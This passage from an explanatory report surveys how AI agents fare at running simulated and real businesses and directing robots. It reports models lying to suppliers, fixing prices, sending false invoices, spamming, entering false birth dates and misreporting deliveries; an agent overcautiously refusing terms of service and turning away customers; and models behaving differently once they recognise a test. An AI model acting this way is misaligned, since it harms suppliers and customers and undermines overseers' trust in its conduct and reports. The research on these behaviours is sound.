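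Anthropic again blames the problem on training models to be helpful. The problem persisted through two model upgrades, though better prompts reduced it. This is evidence against the idea that each new model will run a shop better even if developers don't change how they train it. It is weaker evidence about the effect of model size, because Anthropic does not disclose how large these models are.

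### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, which can give many models the same business. An agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. It finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

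The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, and according to the instructions, nothing else counts. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as a test of reliability over a long task, not of single answers. The models that did best used their tools at a steady rate all year and got good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares three newer models with their predecessors, averaging six runs for each.

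| Product line | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol: $9,619 | GPT-6 Sol: $14,428 |
| Grok | Grok 4.6: $9,047 | Grok 4.7: $10,537 |
| Claude Opus | Opus 5: $11,182 | Opus 5.5: $9,235 |

Results have improved over time. A line through the best model at each date rises by $822 a month, and Grok went from $35 with version 4.3 to $10,537 with version 4.7. Claude Opus is the exception in the table, since the newer model earned $1,947 less than the older one. However, Opus 5's average has a margin of $2,094, so chance could account for the difference. Doing well at office tasks evidently does not guarantee doing well at trade, since Claude Fable 5.1 tied with GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's own office work but averaged only $5,422, about a third of Astra's balance.

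A simulated year cost $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, and Sol earned 93% as much as Astra. If price is a rough guide to model size, the extra size added little to earnings here. GPT-6 Sol earned half as much again as GPT-5.6 Sol, so whatever OpenAI changed between generations mattered more.

These figures include no human score for comparison. The original Vending-Bench included a human baseline, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat it on average, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Vending-Bench and Project Vend*. But all the models' results varied widely, and the models sometimes misread the state of the business and fell into loops they did not recover from. Sonnet 3.7, a later model, lost money running a shop in Anthropic's office. Customers there could argue with it and invent stories, and the average balance in the simulation did not measure how well it would handle that.

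### Profit made by deceiving suppliers

Some of the simulated profit came from lies. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the figure on purpose. This excludes prices that a model misremembered.

Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had requested but not received. The competing supplier matched the false price. In another run, it lowered the prices it had actually paid by about 21% and presented them as its previous distributor's prices. Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers, and it wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had not charged it for, and it was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers.

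The pattern changed unevenly with newer models. When Opus 5 competed against other agents at the same location, it proposed or joined a price cartel in all six games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but still lied to suppliers.

Judged only by the balance, the lies were competent, because they lowered the model's costs. But competent action also has to respect what a situation leaves unstated, and few owners who ask for profit mean that their manager may cheat suppliers or fix prices, which is a crime in the United States. A real supplier might also discover the lie and stop selling to the shop. The qualification problem is awkward here because the instructions did not forbid lying and told the agent that only its balance counted, so someone could follow them literally and still misunderstand the job.

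A balance earned this way is therefore evidence of skill at negotiation, but not of competence at running a business for someone else. Models didn't need to be dishonest to score well. According to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned more than any model that did. Misconduct wasn't enough for a high score either. According to Distill Intelligence's summary of the results, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs and still did poorly.

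The lies also make it harder to compare what models say with what they do. Andon Labs argues in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that models find ways to justify bad conduct to themselves. A model's stated reasons may then sound acceptable when its action is not, and a researcher who checked only the reasons would miss the problem.

### A model that recognised the test

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth on Vending-Bench 2 with $9,628, while Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about Andon Labs' findings, reports that Fable 5.2 recognized it was in a test. It recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product has a reference price, a base sales level and a fixed price sensitivity. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale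 prices, and it bargained so weakly that it paid 40% more for the same goods.

Fable 5.2's suspicions were partly correct, because the simulation does include dishonest suppliers and sudden bankruptcies. But the rules still rewarded profit, so small orders at high prices were a poor response even for an agent certain it was in a test. Fable 5.2 could describe how the simulation generated sales but did not use that knowledge to trade well.

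Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to caution, and 新智元 also mentions weak memory. Fable 5.2 still earned far more than Fable 5.1 had. Someone would have to run the same business without the signs of a test to measure how much the suspicion reduced its earnings.

Recognising a test can also improve a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took an environment designed to tempt models into cheating and added one sentence telling the model it was in a benchmark. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

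In its own audits, Anthropic also found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a sister model of Fable 5.2, and in 32% to 36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the effect's size or direction. Researchers cannot correct a Vending-Bench score for test awareness without knowing whether it raised or lowered the score. If newer models recognise tests more often, the distortion will also differ between generations, which makes a trend in simulated profit harder to trust.

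### Real customers

When a model runs a shop with real customers, the money is real even if the model suspects a test. Andon Labs has put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco and another, Mona, in charge of a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed the lease, then gave Mona a budget and full authority to run the café. According to Distill Intelligence, Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, closed business deals and lost money on an event that it accepted for the publicity.

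Those sales figures don't subtract rent, wages and ingredients, and some customers probably came because an AI ran the café. Mona did much of the work of running it, but we would need full accounts and a similar café with a human manager to judge how well.

Other real ventures have gone badly. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial in which the model took over a working phone app with 61 users. The model made several sound changes to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It gained five users and no revenue, and Bottleneck Labs puts the loss at $447. The model was competent at programming, where it could work directly on the existing code, but struggled to find people who wanted the product.

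Bottleneck Labs later gave each of seven models $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs voided them immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Almost every model chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, one for more than 40 hours without a break.

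### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs published a more controlled trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in December 2026. Three models each had to think up and run five real businesses. Faisal (2026) gives the rules in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Each business started with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, email and a way to take payments. The agents could not approach strangers to make sales and were supposed to work without human help. They had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy, and offer something a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses opened on 30 November, ran for 77 hours and lost money.

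| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The fifteen businesses lost a total of $2,742 over 77 hours, not counting the cost of running the models. The ranking is by profit, so the model that sold nothing came first, and a business that spent nothing would have beaten all fifteen. Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, filed 21 requests for human help, and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away willing customers. It had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable course. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Andon Labs thought Astra based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data. The conclusion was correct over 77 hours,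 but a business that followed it for a year would fail.

Fable 5.2 came closer to running businesses. Its most successful products were same-day funeral programmes and reports on energy rules for builders, though the funeral business also lost $503, the most of the fifteen businesses. All the sales in the trial came through Google advertisements. Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while Faisal gives about 4% as typical for a site run by people.

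The five Fable businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013 in total, so they spent about $1,711. If 4% of their clicks had led to orders and customers had spent the same amount on average, they would have taken in about $1,642. That is still slightly less than they spent, even before the cost of filling the extra orders. Better web pages alone would therefore have brought Fable close to breaking even, but it also needed cheaper advertising or higher prices.

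The models also differed in conduct. Gemini 4 Neon entered invented birth dates on two sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date and left some tasks undone that Neon completed by itself. A count of completed tasks would favour Neon here because, like a bank balance, it does not measure honesty.

The trial is too small and short to support a strong conclusion about what these models can do. With only five businesses per model, luck could have had a large effect on the results. The holiday season also affects demand, and 77 hours is very little time to find customers, learn from them and recover the cost of advertising. The trial had no comparison group of people working under the same rules, and many people might also have lost money under those rules. The 4% figure can't replace that comparison because it describes existing sites,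 not businesses in their first three days.

The order of the models is still worth comparing with the simulation. Fable 5.2 was twelfth on Vending-Bench 2 but made 11 of the 12 real sales and spent more than either of its rivals, so it is not always as timid as it was in the simulation. GPT-6 Astra had been near the top of the simulation, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing. The two jobs are different, because a simulated vending machine stands where people already pass and buy, so the agent only has to supply them well, while an agent with a new website first has to find out who wants what.

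## Robots directed by language models

The models that ran shops worked through text, and people carried the stock. A model that directs a robot can fail in more ways, because it also has to locate objects from camera images and move a machine among them. A robot that drops a cup on the way to the kitchen may still have been right to take it there. Researchers have to separate failures of judgement from failures of perception and movement, because only failures of judgement are direct evidence of whether models can turn what they know into sensible choices.

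### From words to movement

One way to connect a language model to a robot is to let the model plan in words and leave the movement to other programs. SayCan, which Google researchers published in 2022, is a well-known early example. Its robot had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description. The language model estimated how likely each description was as the next step towards the user's request. Another program, trained on attempts at the skills, estimated the chance that each skill would succeed from the robot's current position. SayCan multiplied the two estimates:

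score(skill) = P(description | request) × P(success | current state)

In a made-up example, a user has spilled a drink, and the sponge is on the far side of the kitchen.

| Skill | Usefulness | Feasibility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Go to the sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the bin | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

If the robot chose skills by usefulness alone, it would try to grab a sponge it cannot reach. Multiplying usefulness by feasibility makes it go to the sponge first. Once it is there, the feasibility of picking up the sponge might rise to 0.90, which would give that skill a score of 0.45.

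SayCan therefore learned from practice what the robot could do from where it stood, which the language model could not learn from text. But its feasibility score measures only whether a skill will succeed. If the user has left the room, the score for carrying a drink to the empty chair can still be high, even though the trip is pointless.

The other approach uses a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, started as a model of images and text. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained it further on a mixture of web data and robot recordings. RT-2 produced movements as tokens, so it moved an arm the same way it produced text, by predicting the next token.

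Many newer VLAs produce a short run of movements at once, by a method called flow matching. During training, the program mixes a demonstrated run of movements A with random noise ε:

A_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA

where τ lies between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict A − ε, the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration. In use, it starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions for a few steps until it has a usable movement. This is still imitation, so the robot can still drift into situations that no demonstration covered.

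Leading systems now combine the two approaches. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a pair of models from Google DeepMind, a VLA that moves the robot and an "embodied reasoning" (ER) model that plans. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) presents a successor that can control a humanoid robot from its feet to its fingertips. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes the matching planner, which directs lower-level control models through the steps of a task. Because the planner is a separate model, researchers can test its judgement without testing how well the robot moves.

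### Passing the butter

Andon Labs built a household test of this kind, *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025). The robot had wheels, a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, and was simple enough not to need a VLA. Standard software mapped the building and steered the robot around obstacles. The language model received photographs and a map, and chose commands such as driving forward, going to a point on the map, waiting or sending a message.

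The errand was to pass the butter. The researchers tested five parts of it separately and then the whole:

- **Search:** leave the charging dock and find some packages near the exit.
- **Infer:** work out which package holds the butter, from signs such as a label about keeping food cold.
- **Absence:** take the butter to a user who is no longer at the place marked on the map, notice this, and ask or look elsewhere.
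- **Wait:** deliver the butter and stay until the user confirms having taken it.
- **Plan:** reach the kitchen in moves of at most four metres.
- **Whole errand:** collect the butter, deliver it and return to the dock within 15 minutes.

Each model attempted each task five times. Three people who didn't know the tasks or the layout beforehand also steered the robot, using a web page that gave them the same tools as the models.

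| | Search | Infer | Absence | Wait | Plan | Whole errand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 27% |
| Grok 4 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
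| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The worst results came on the two tasks that depend most on what the user left unsaid. No model detected that the user was missing in any of 30 attempts. This is close to the case that SayCan's score would miss, though some models may have misread the photograph. Asking each model whether anyone was at the desk would show whether it had. On the waiting task, Grok 4 reported that it had delivered the butter, and six seconds later it was back on its dock. One of the three people failed this task too, so the request to deliver the butter "and head back to charge" was probably somewhat unclear.

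Other failures had more to do with spatial reasoning. Asked to reach the kitchen in short moves, models picked points along a straight line to it and ignored the walls. Sharrock and colleagues attributed Claude's 60% score to luck, because its failed attempts happened to carry the robot around the corner. When Claude had to find the butter, it guessed the right bag, turned to get a better view, lost track of its position and gave up. The attempt counted as a failure.

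The robot fell down stairs twice during testing, and the falls showed both kinds of failure. The first happened because the model lacked a fact about its own body: nobody had told it that it had wheels. Once told, it avoided stairs, but it later approached some to photograph them as a warning and rolled over the edge because of poor control. Sharrock and colleagues note that nobody could list every such fact about the body of a more complicated robot, which is another instance of the qualification problem.

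On Butter-Bench, the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had tuned for robotics. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that such tuning does not greatly improve practical intelligence, but the evidence is weak. The models succeeded 12 and 8 times in 30 attempts each, a difference that could easily be chance. ER 1.5 also responds about as fast as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Google may have built it on that smaller model, in which case size could explain its lower score. In four tests of its own, however, Google DeepMind (2026) found that the tuned ER 1.6 beat the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash. One of those tests was reading instruments, which requires vision more than social understanding. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) identifies the newest planner's base model as Gemini 3.5 Flash, so testing the planner and its base model on Butter-Bench would make a much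 fairer comparison.

### Newer models with different controls

All six models in the Butter-Bench results date from 2025. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on other, mostly simulated robots and varied how much of the movement each model had to handle itself. On the paper's combined scale, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.115 and the much newer Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.389.

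Even the best model completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, when it had to direct a robotic arm movement by movement. On a subset of ten tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it could place a cursor on the camera image to get the identity and distance of the object there. In navigation, a compass reading helped every model. Neither aid indicated what to do next, so much of the failure without them came from lacking information about where things were.

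Models have also become better at reading images. Older Claude models did better when given a written description of the scene instead of the picture, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse with the description. Longer reasoning helped a lot in the addition task but made little difference to most models here.

Berman and colleagues tested judgement more directly by making the language model supervise a VLA. The VLA proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. On familiar tasks, every language model interfered so often that it did worse than the VLA would have done alone. The researchers then added three new tasks that the VLA could never complete alone. Opus 4 and 4.1 followed the VLA's proposals about as often as they had on the familiar tasks, so they were apparently not judging whether the proposals were good. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 followed the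 proposals much less often on the new tasks, but usually didn't find a better movement. Only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share of the new tasks.

Successive models got better at noticing that a situation had changed, even though the robot stayed the same. But Mythos Preview overrode the VLA too often on the familiar tasks, where it did worse than Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models' judgment of when to step in evidently improved less steadily than their ability to do something useful afterwards.

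Programming a robot is much easier for a language model than steering one. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 connected to a four-legged robot and wrote software for it. It finished four tasks in under ten minutes, compared with 181 minutes for a team of Anthropic employees who had used Opus 4.1 the year before, and 361 minutes for a team without a model. But its program could not nudge a beach ball gently back to the start, which people managed with a hand controller after some practice. This fits Moravec's paradox and the idea that some skill is hard to put into words, although the human teams' programs had also failed to return the ball.

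Ilie and colleagues attribute the progress to "much more general scaling" and say that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics. This is evidence that the gains, which were largely in programming, did not require practice on robots. As with other commercial models, it doesn't show that model size caused the gains.

### Feasibility without a camera

*GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can infer from its surroundings what it is able to do. It replaces the robot with a written simulation, so the test involves no perception or movement. In the paper's example, an agent must clear a workbench that holds a mug, a 50-kilogram spool of cable and a coffee stain. The instruction doesn't mention that the spool is too heavy for one agent or that removing the stain takes a cloth.

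The benchmark first appeared in August 2025, and its current results cover 15 models, including several from 2026. Some tasks state the action explicitly. Others require the agent to fetch a tool, compare objects (to find the heaviest cup, for example), or realise that it needs a partner. The hardest tasks combine several of these demands with cooperation. The table gives success rates for some of the models.

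| | Direct command | Needs a tool | Compares objects | Needs a partner, unstated | Combined, with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.3% | 89.9% | 55.7% | 91.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.6% | 80.0% | 77.8% | 77.5% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.1% | 82.3% | 56.3% | 63.0% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.1% | 85.8% | 41.9% | 84.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 89.7% | 56.4% | 57.4% | 65.4% | 28.6% |
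| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 40.2% | 15.4% | 22.2% | 13.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.6% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, fine-tuned | 76.3% | 45.0% | 33.5% | 5.5% | 1.0% |

Wang and colleagues summarise their results as a fall in success from 85–96% on fully specified tasks to 29–53% when feasibility depends on something unstated, but the lower range matches only the hardest category. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 92.5% of the time when told to cooperate and 91.0% when it had to work out for itself that it needed help. In text, at least, the best models almost always recognise when they need help with a task, such as carrying a heavy table.

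Comparing objects was a separate weakness. Across 12 of the stronger models, skill at comparing objects was almost unrelated to skill with tools or partners, whereas models that were better with tools tended to be better with partners too. An average over all categories hides this weakness. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 scored within a point of each other overall but differed by 36 points at comparing objects.

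The researchers also gave models a complete description of the surroundings, so that they didn't have to explore. The largest Qwen model's success with tools rose by 27.6 points, but its success at recognising an unstated need for a partner fell by 22.9. The description included the tools' locations, but the extra detail made the one relevant fact about the table harder to pick out. Dreyfus had predicted this kind of problem for rule-based programs, and here it affected a trained network, though a now old one.

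The three Qwen models improved greatly in every category from 3 to 72 billion parameters. From 7 to 72 billion, however, the shortfall on comparing objects, relative to following a direct command, grew from 18 to 32 points, while the shortfall for an unstated partner shrank from 27 to 24. Larger models performed better, but the gap between stated and unstated requirements did not reliably narrow. Wang and colleagues conclude that the problem is "irreducible to scaling", which is too strong for evidence from one model family, especially when Claude Opus 4.6 has a shortfall of only five points on tools.

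Training also mattered. DeepSeek-R1 is the same size as DeepSeek-V3 but had RL training in reasoning. It was 21.5 points better than V3 at recognising the need for a partner, but 14.4 points worse at comparing objects.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen on about 20,000 steps from successful runs by the largest. It learned to follow direct commands and, to a fair extent, to use tools, and its overall average was higher than that of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. But it hardly learned to recognise when it needed a partner. The researchers take this to mean that imitation teaches patterns of action but not what should trigger cooperation. However, the model succeeded only 22.5% of the time even when the instruction told it to cooperate, so part of what it lacked was the ability to cooperate. The largest model had complete information about its surroundings when it produced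 the runs, but the smallest did not when tested. Similarly, in Ortega and colleagues' box example, the imitator cannot see what the expert acted on.

### Larger models in the same robot

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of size more directly in *ScaleVLA*. They took existing vision-language models with 2 to 552 billion parameters, left them unchanged, and trained the same movement network on top of each, using the same demonstrations. The table shows success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects or surroundings after training.

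| Vision-language model | Familiar (LIBERO) | Altered (LIBERO-PRO) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 91.2% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 93.6% | 22.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion | 90.7% | 23.3% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 8 billion | 93.7% | 31.3% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 32 billion | 94.0% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552 billion | 96.1% | 45.1% |

The largest model was clearly the best, and its lead was widest where conditions had changed. It also needed fewer examples to learn. With five demonstrations per task on one part of LIBERO, it succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 39% for the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos model. With fifty demonstrations, the rates were 95% and 86%.

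Size may not be the reason, though, because DeepSeek's model comes from a different developer, has a different design and received more than twice as many tokens per observation. Within the two families where size is the main difference, larger models did somewhat better on familiar tasks but not consistently better on altered ones, where the 32-billion-parameter Qwen did worse than the 2-billion-parameter one.

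On a real two-armed robot that had to plug in a phone charger, the 552-billion-parameter version succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts from the usual position, and the 2-billion version succeeded in 4. π0.5, which has a much smaller vision-language model that had already trained on a large amount of robot data, succeeded in 8. With the charger or the socket moved, the 552-billion version succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts, the 2-billion version in 5 and π0.5 in 7, so training on robot data made up for most of the difference in size. All the failures from the usual position happened while the robot was inserting the plug, after it had picked up the charger and passed it between its hands. The larger model was better at precise alignment, which doesn't show better judgement about what to do.

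### More robot data and unfamiliar homes

Text is plentiful, but recordings of robots at work are scarce and expensive. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a report from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes a cheaper method in which people did everyday tasks with hand-held grippers fitted with cameras, which recorded the movements without a robot. The developers trained models on different amounts of these recordings, then gave each the same further training on robot data. They tested the robots on four tasks, including packing a bag and tidying a sofa, in places and with objects that were not in the training data.

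| 5-billion-parameter model | Success | | All 20,000 hours | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hand-held recordings | 26% | | 2 billion parameters | 61% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% | | 5 billion parameters | 75% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% | | 10 billion parameters | 79% |

The first 2,500 hours of recordings made the largest difference. After that, each doubling of the data added about 7 points on average, and each doubling of the model about 9. Model size therefore matters as well as practice, but without the recordings the 5-billion-parameter model failed three times out of four. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) likewise reports that success kept rising as real robot data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off.

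How much additional data helps depends on what kind it is. *The Curse of Precision*, summarizing earlier work, reports that adding new settings helps far more than adding demonstrations in the same setting. But *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) found that simply pooling recordings from different kinds of robot often made performance worse.

More data may also improve movement faster than planning. In *RoboInter* (2026), a movement model given perfect intermediate instructions gained more readily from extra data than a system that had to produce those instructions itself. If this holds more widely, robots' success rates could rise mostly because their movement improves.

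The Xiaomi robots were in new rooms, but they had trained on the four tasks. In a simulated kitchen benchmark, the same system completed 80% of single-step tasks, 57% of longer tasks it had trained on, and 32% of longer tasks that combined steps in new ways. On another benchmark's open-ended instructions, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. Those instructions are the closest to ordinary requests from people, but a robot can fail them because of its grip as well as its judgement.

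Results from real homes are more encouraging. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that the company Physical Intelligence trained its robot-control model π0.5 on data from about 104 homes. In bedrooms it had never seen, it tidied almost as well as a version trained in the test homes, although it often needed more than one try. A later version folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home.

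Such demonstrations were still rare when Rivière and Denain surveyed the field in February 2026. They found robots that picked goods in warehouses with over 99% reliability, but none that could clean a whole kitchen. Warehouses are easier because the owner can arrange them around the robot. Nobody had tested whether a robot that loads an empty dishwasher can also load one that is nearly full. A language model could probably explain what to do with the last few plates, but the robot also has to see that they won't fit.

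## Why researchers read the same gap differently

A robot that leaves the last plates on the counter may have misjudged the job, or its camera may not have shown that the rack was full. Researchers who agree on every detail of such a failure can still disagree about whether the robot lacked the ability, how much to expect of people in the same position, and what made the next model better.

### Competence and performance

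In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a particular occasion. English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed", and most struggle to follow "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped", even though they know the rules involved. Competence in this sense is an underlying ability, so a model could have it and still perform poorly.

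The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He started from research on infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity but stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They evidently expect things to fall, but their poor control of their hands hides this knowledge. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

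The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that people who study language models are too quick to treat a failure as proof of a missing ability. They describe three kinds of obstacle:

- **Extra demands of the test.** A model may do worse when asked which of two sentences is better English than when researchers simply compare the probabilities it gives the two sentences.
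- **Too little computation.** Millière and Rathkopf gave an experimental model a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the glow sticks were too big, with "glow sticks" left blank. After a few internal steps the model favoured "jars". After more steps it favoured the right answer.
- **Interference.** A small network trained on arithmetic can contain a general method for getting the answer while memorised answers still override it.

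Millière and Rathkopf argue that an ability still exists when other processes override it, because researchers can isolate the working mechanism. Someone might object that such an ability is just fragile. Their argument is a good answer for a scientist who wants to know what the network has learned, but not for a customer whose order the agent got wrong.

### When the defence cannot lose

If defenders can blame any failure on an obstacle they have not identified, no result could count against a model. In their 2024 preprint, *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf defined competence as the capacity to meet a standard "under ideal conditions". In the published version, they changed this to "under fair testing conditions", partly to exclude conditions in which a model is merely lucky. But they define fair conditions as those free of obstacles, so the definition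 helps only if researchers can decide what counts as an obstacle without looking at the result.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a model's failure shows it lacks an ability only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having that ability. This is reasonable as long as the rival explanation is good and not merely possible. To show that it is good, someone defending the model's ability should name the obstacle in advance, predict that the model will succeed once the obstacle is removed, and remove it without doing part of the task for the model.

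The last condition causes the most disagreement. Lewis and Mitchell found that models got worse at letter puzzles when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a program to help. The reply is fair, because someone can grasp an analogy without being good at counting. It would be less fair to say that Gemma 2 could play the button game once software had pressed every button for it, because deciding to try the buttons was much of the skill.

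*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) offers a way to test such explanations. It defines a model's capability on a task X as

Cap(X; a) = P(X succeeds | do(A = a))

where A is the information the task depends on. The researchers leave this information alone, supply it correctly, or replace it with something false. In a made-up example, a robot puts the last plates away properly 30% of the time. If telling it truthfully how much room is left raises this to 85%, its main problem was perception. If success rises only to 35%, the problem lies in what it does with the information. The false version measures whether the robot trusts what it is told over what it sees. This works well for a fact the robot couldn't see, but not when the skill under test is realising that the fact matters, because supplying the fact draws attention to it.

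Millière and Rathkopf think looking inside the network is the best way to tell a missing mechanism from a suppressed one. But they warn that researchers can decode information the network does not use, a problem that also affected Okcu and colleagues' probes.

### Long chains and limited memory

*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) rejects the defence more broadly. People find sentences harder as more clauses are nested inside one another, which linguists attribute to limited working memory. According to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how current models handle such sentences, so there is no meaningful distinction between their competence and their performance.

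Evidence that Millière and Rathkopf cite weakens this argument. People had seemed better than models at nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better. The extra steps that changed "jars" to "glow sticks" also show that more computation can change an answer, at least in a model built to use it.

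Results from a newer test can be read either way. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs questions about chains of "in front of" and "behind" relations and checks whether a model gets both right, both wrong, or one of each. Invariance is the share of pairs where the model gets both right or both wrong. The table gives GPT-4.1's results.

| Length of chain | Accuracy | Invariance | Both right |
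|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.3% | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| 1,024 | 73.1% | 67.3% | 56.8% |

On the longest chains, the model got exactly one answer right in 32.7% of pairs. Accuracy counts each of these pairs as half a success, so it looks much better than the last column. GPT-5's invariance at this length was 67.0%, no better than GPT-4.1's.

The paper concludes that the models fail its condition for competence over the full range of lengths. A defender of the models can reply that nobody could follow 1,024 links in their head, and that linguists attribute the same kind of decline with length in people to memory. The result shows that a high score on short problems doesn't guarantee a high score on long ones, but it doesn't show whether the models lack the rule or lose their place while applying it.

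### What it takes to have a capability

Suppose a model says, when asked, that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, but still recommends walking there. Whether the model is capable of giving the right advice depends on what "capable" means.

A simple definition says that a model can do something if there is some set-up in which it does it reliably. This is too generous. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will give the right answer to 23 + 34, without adding anything. Philosophers have long analysed human abilities with a conditional, which says roughly that people can do what they would succeed in doing if they tried. The conditional analysis of model abilities adapts this to machines:

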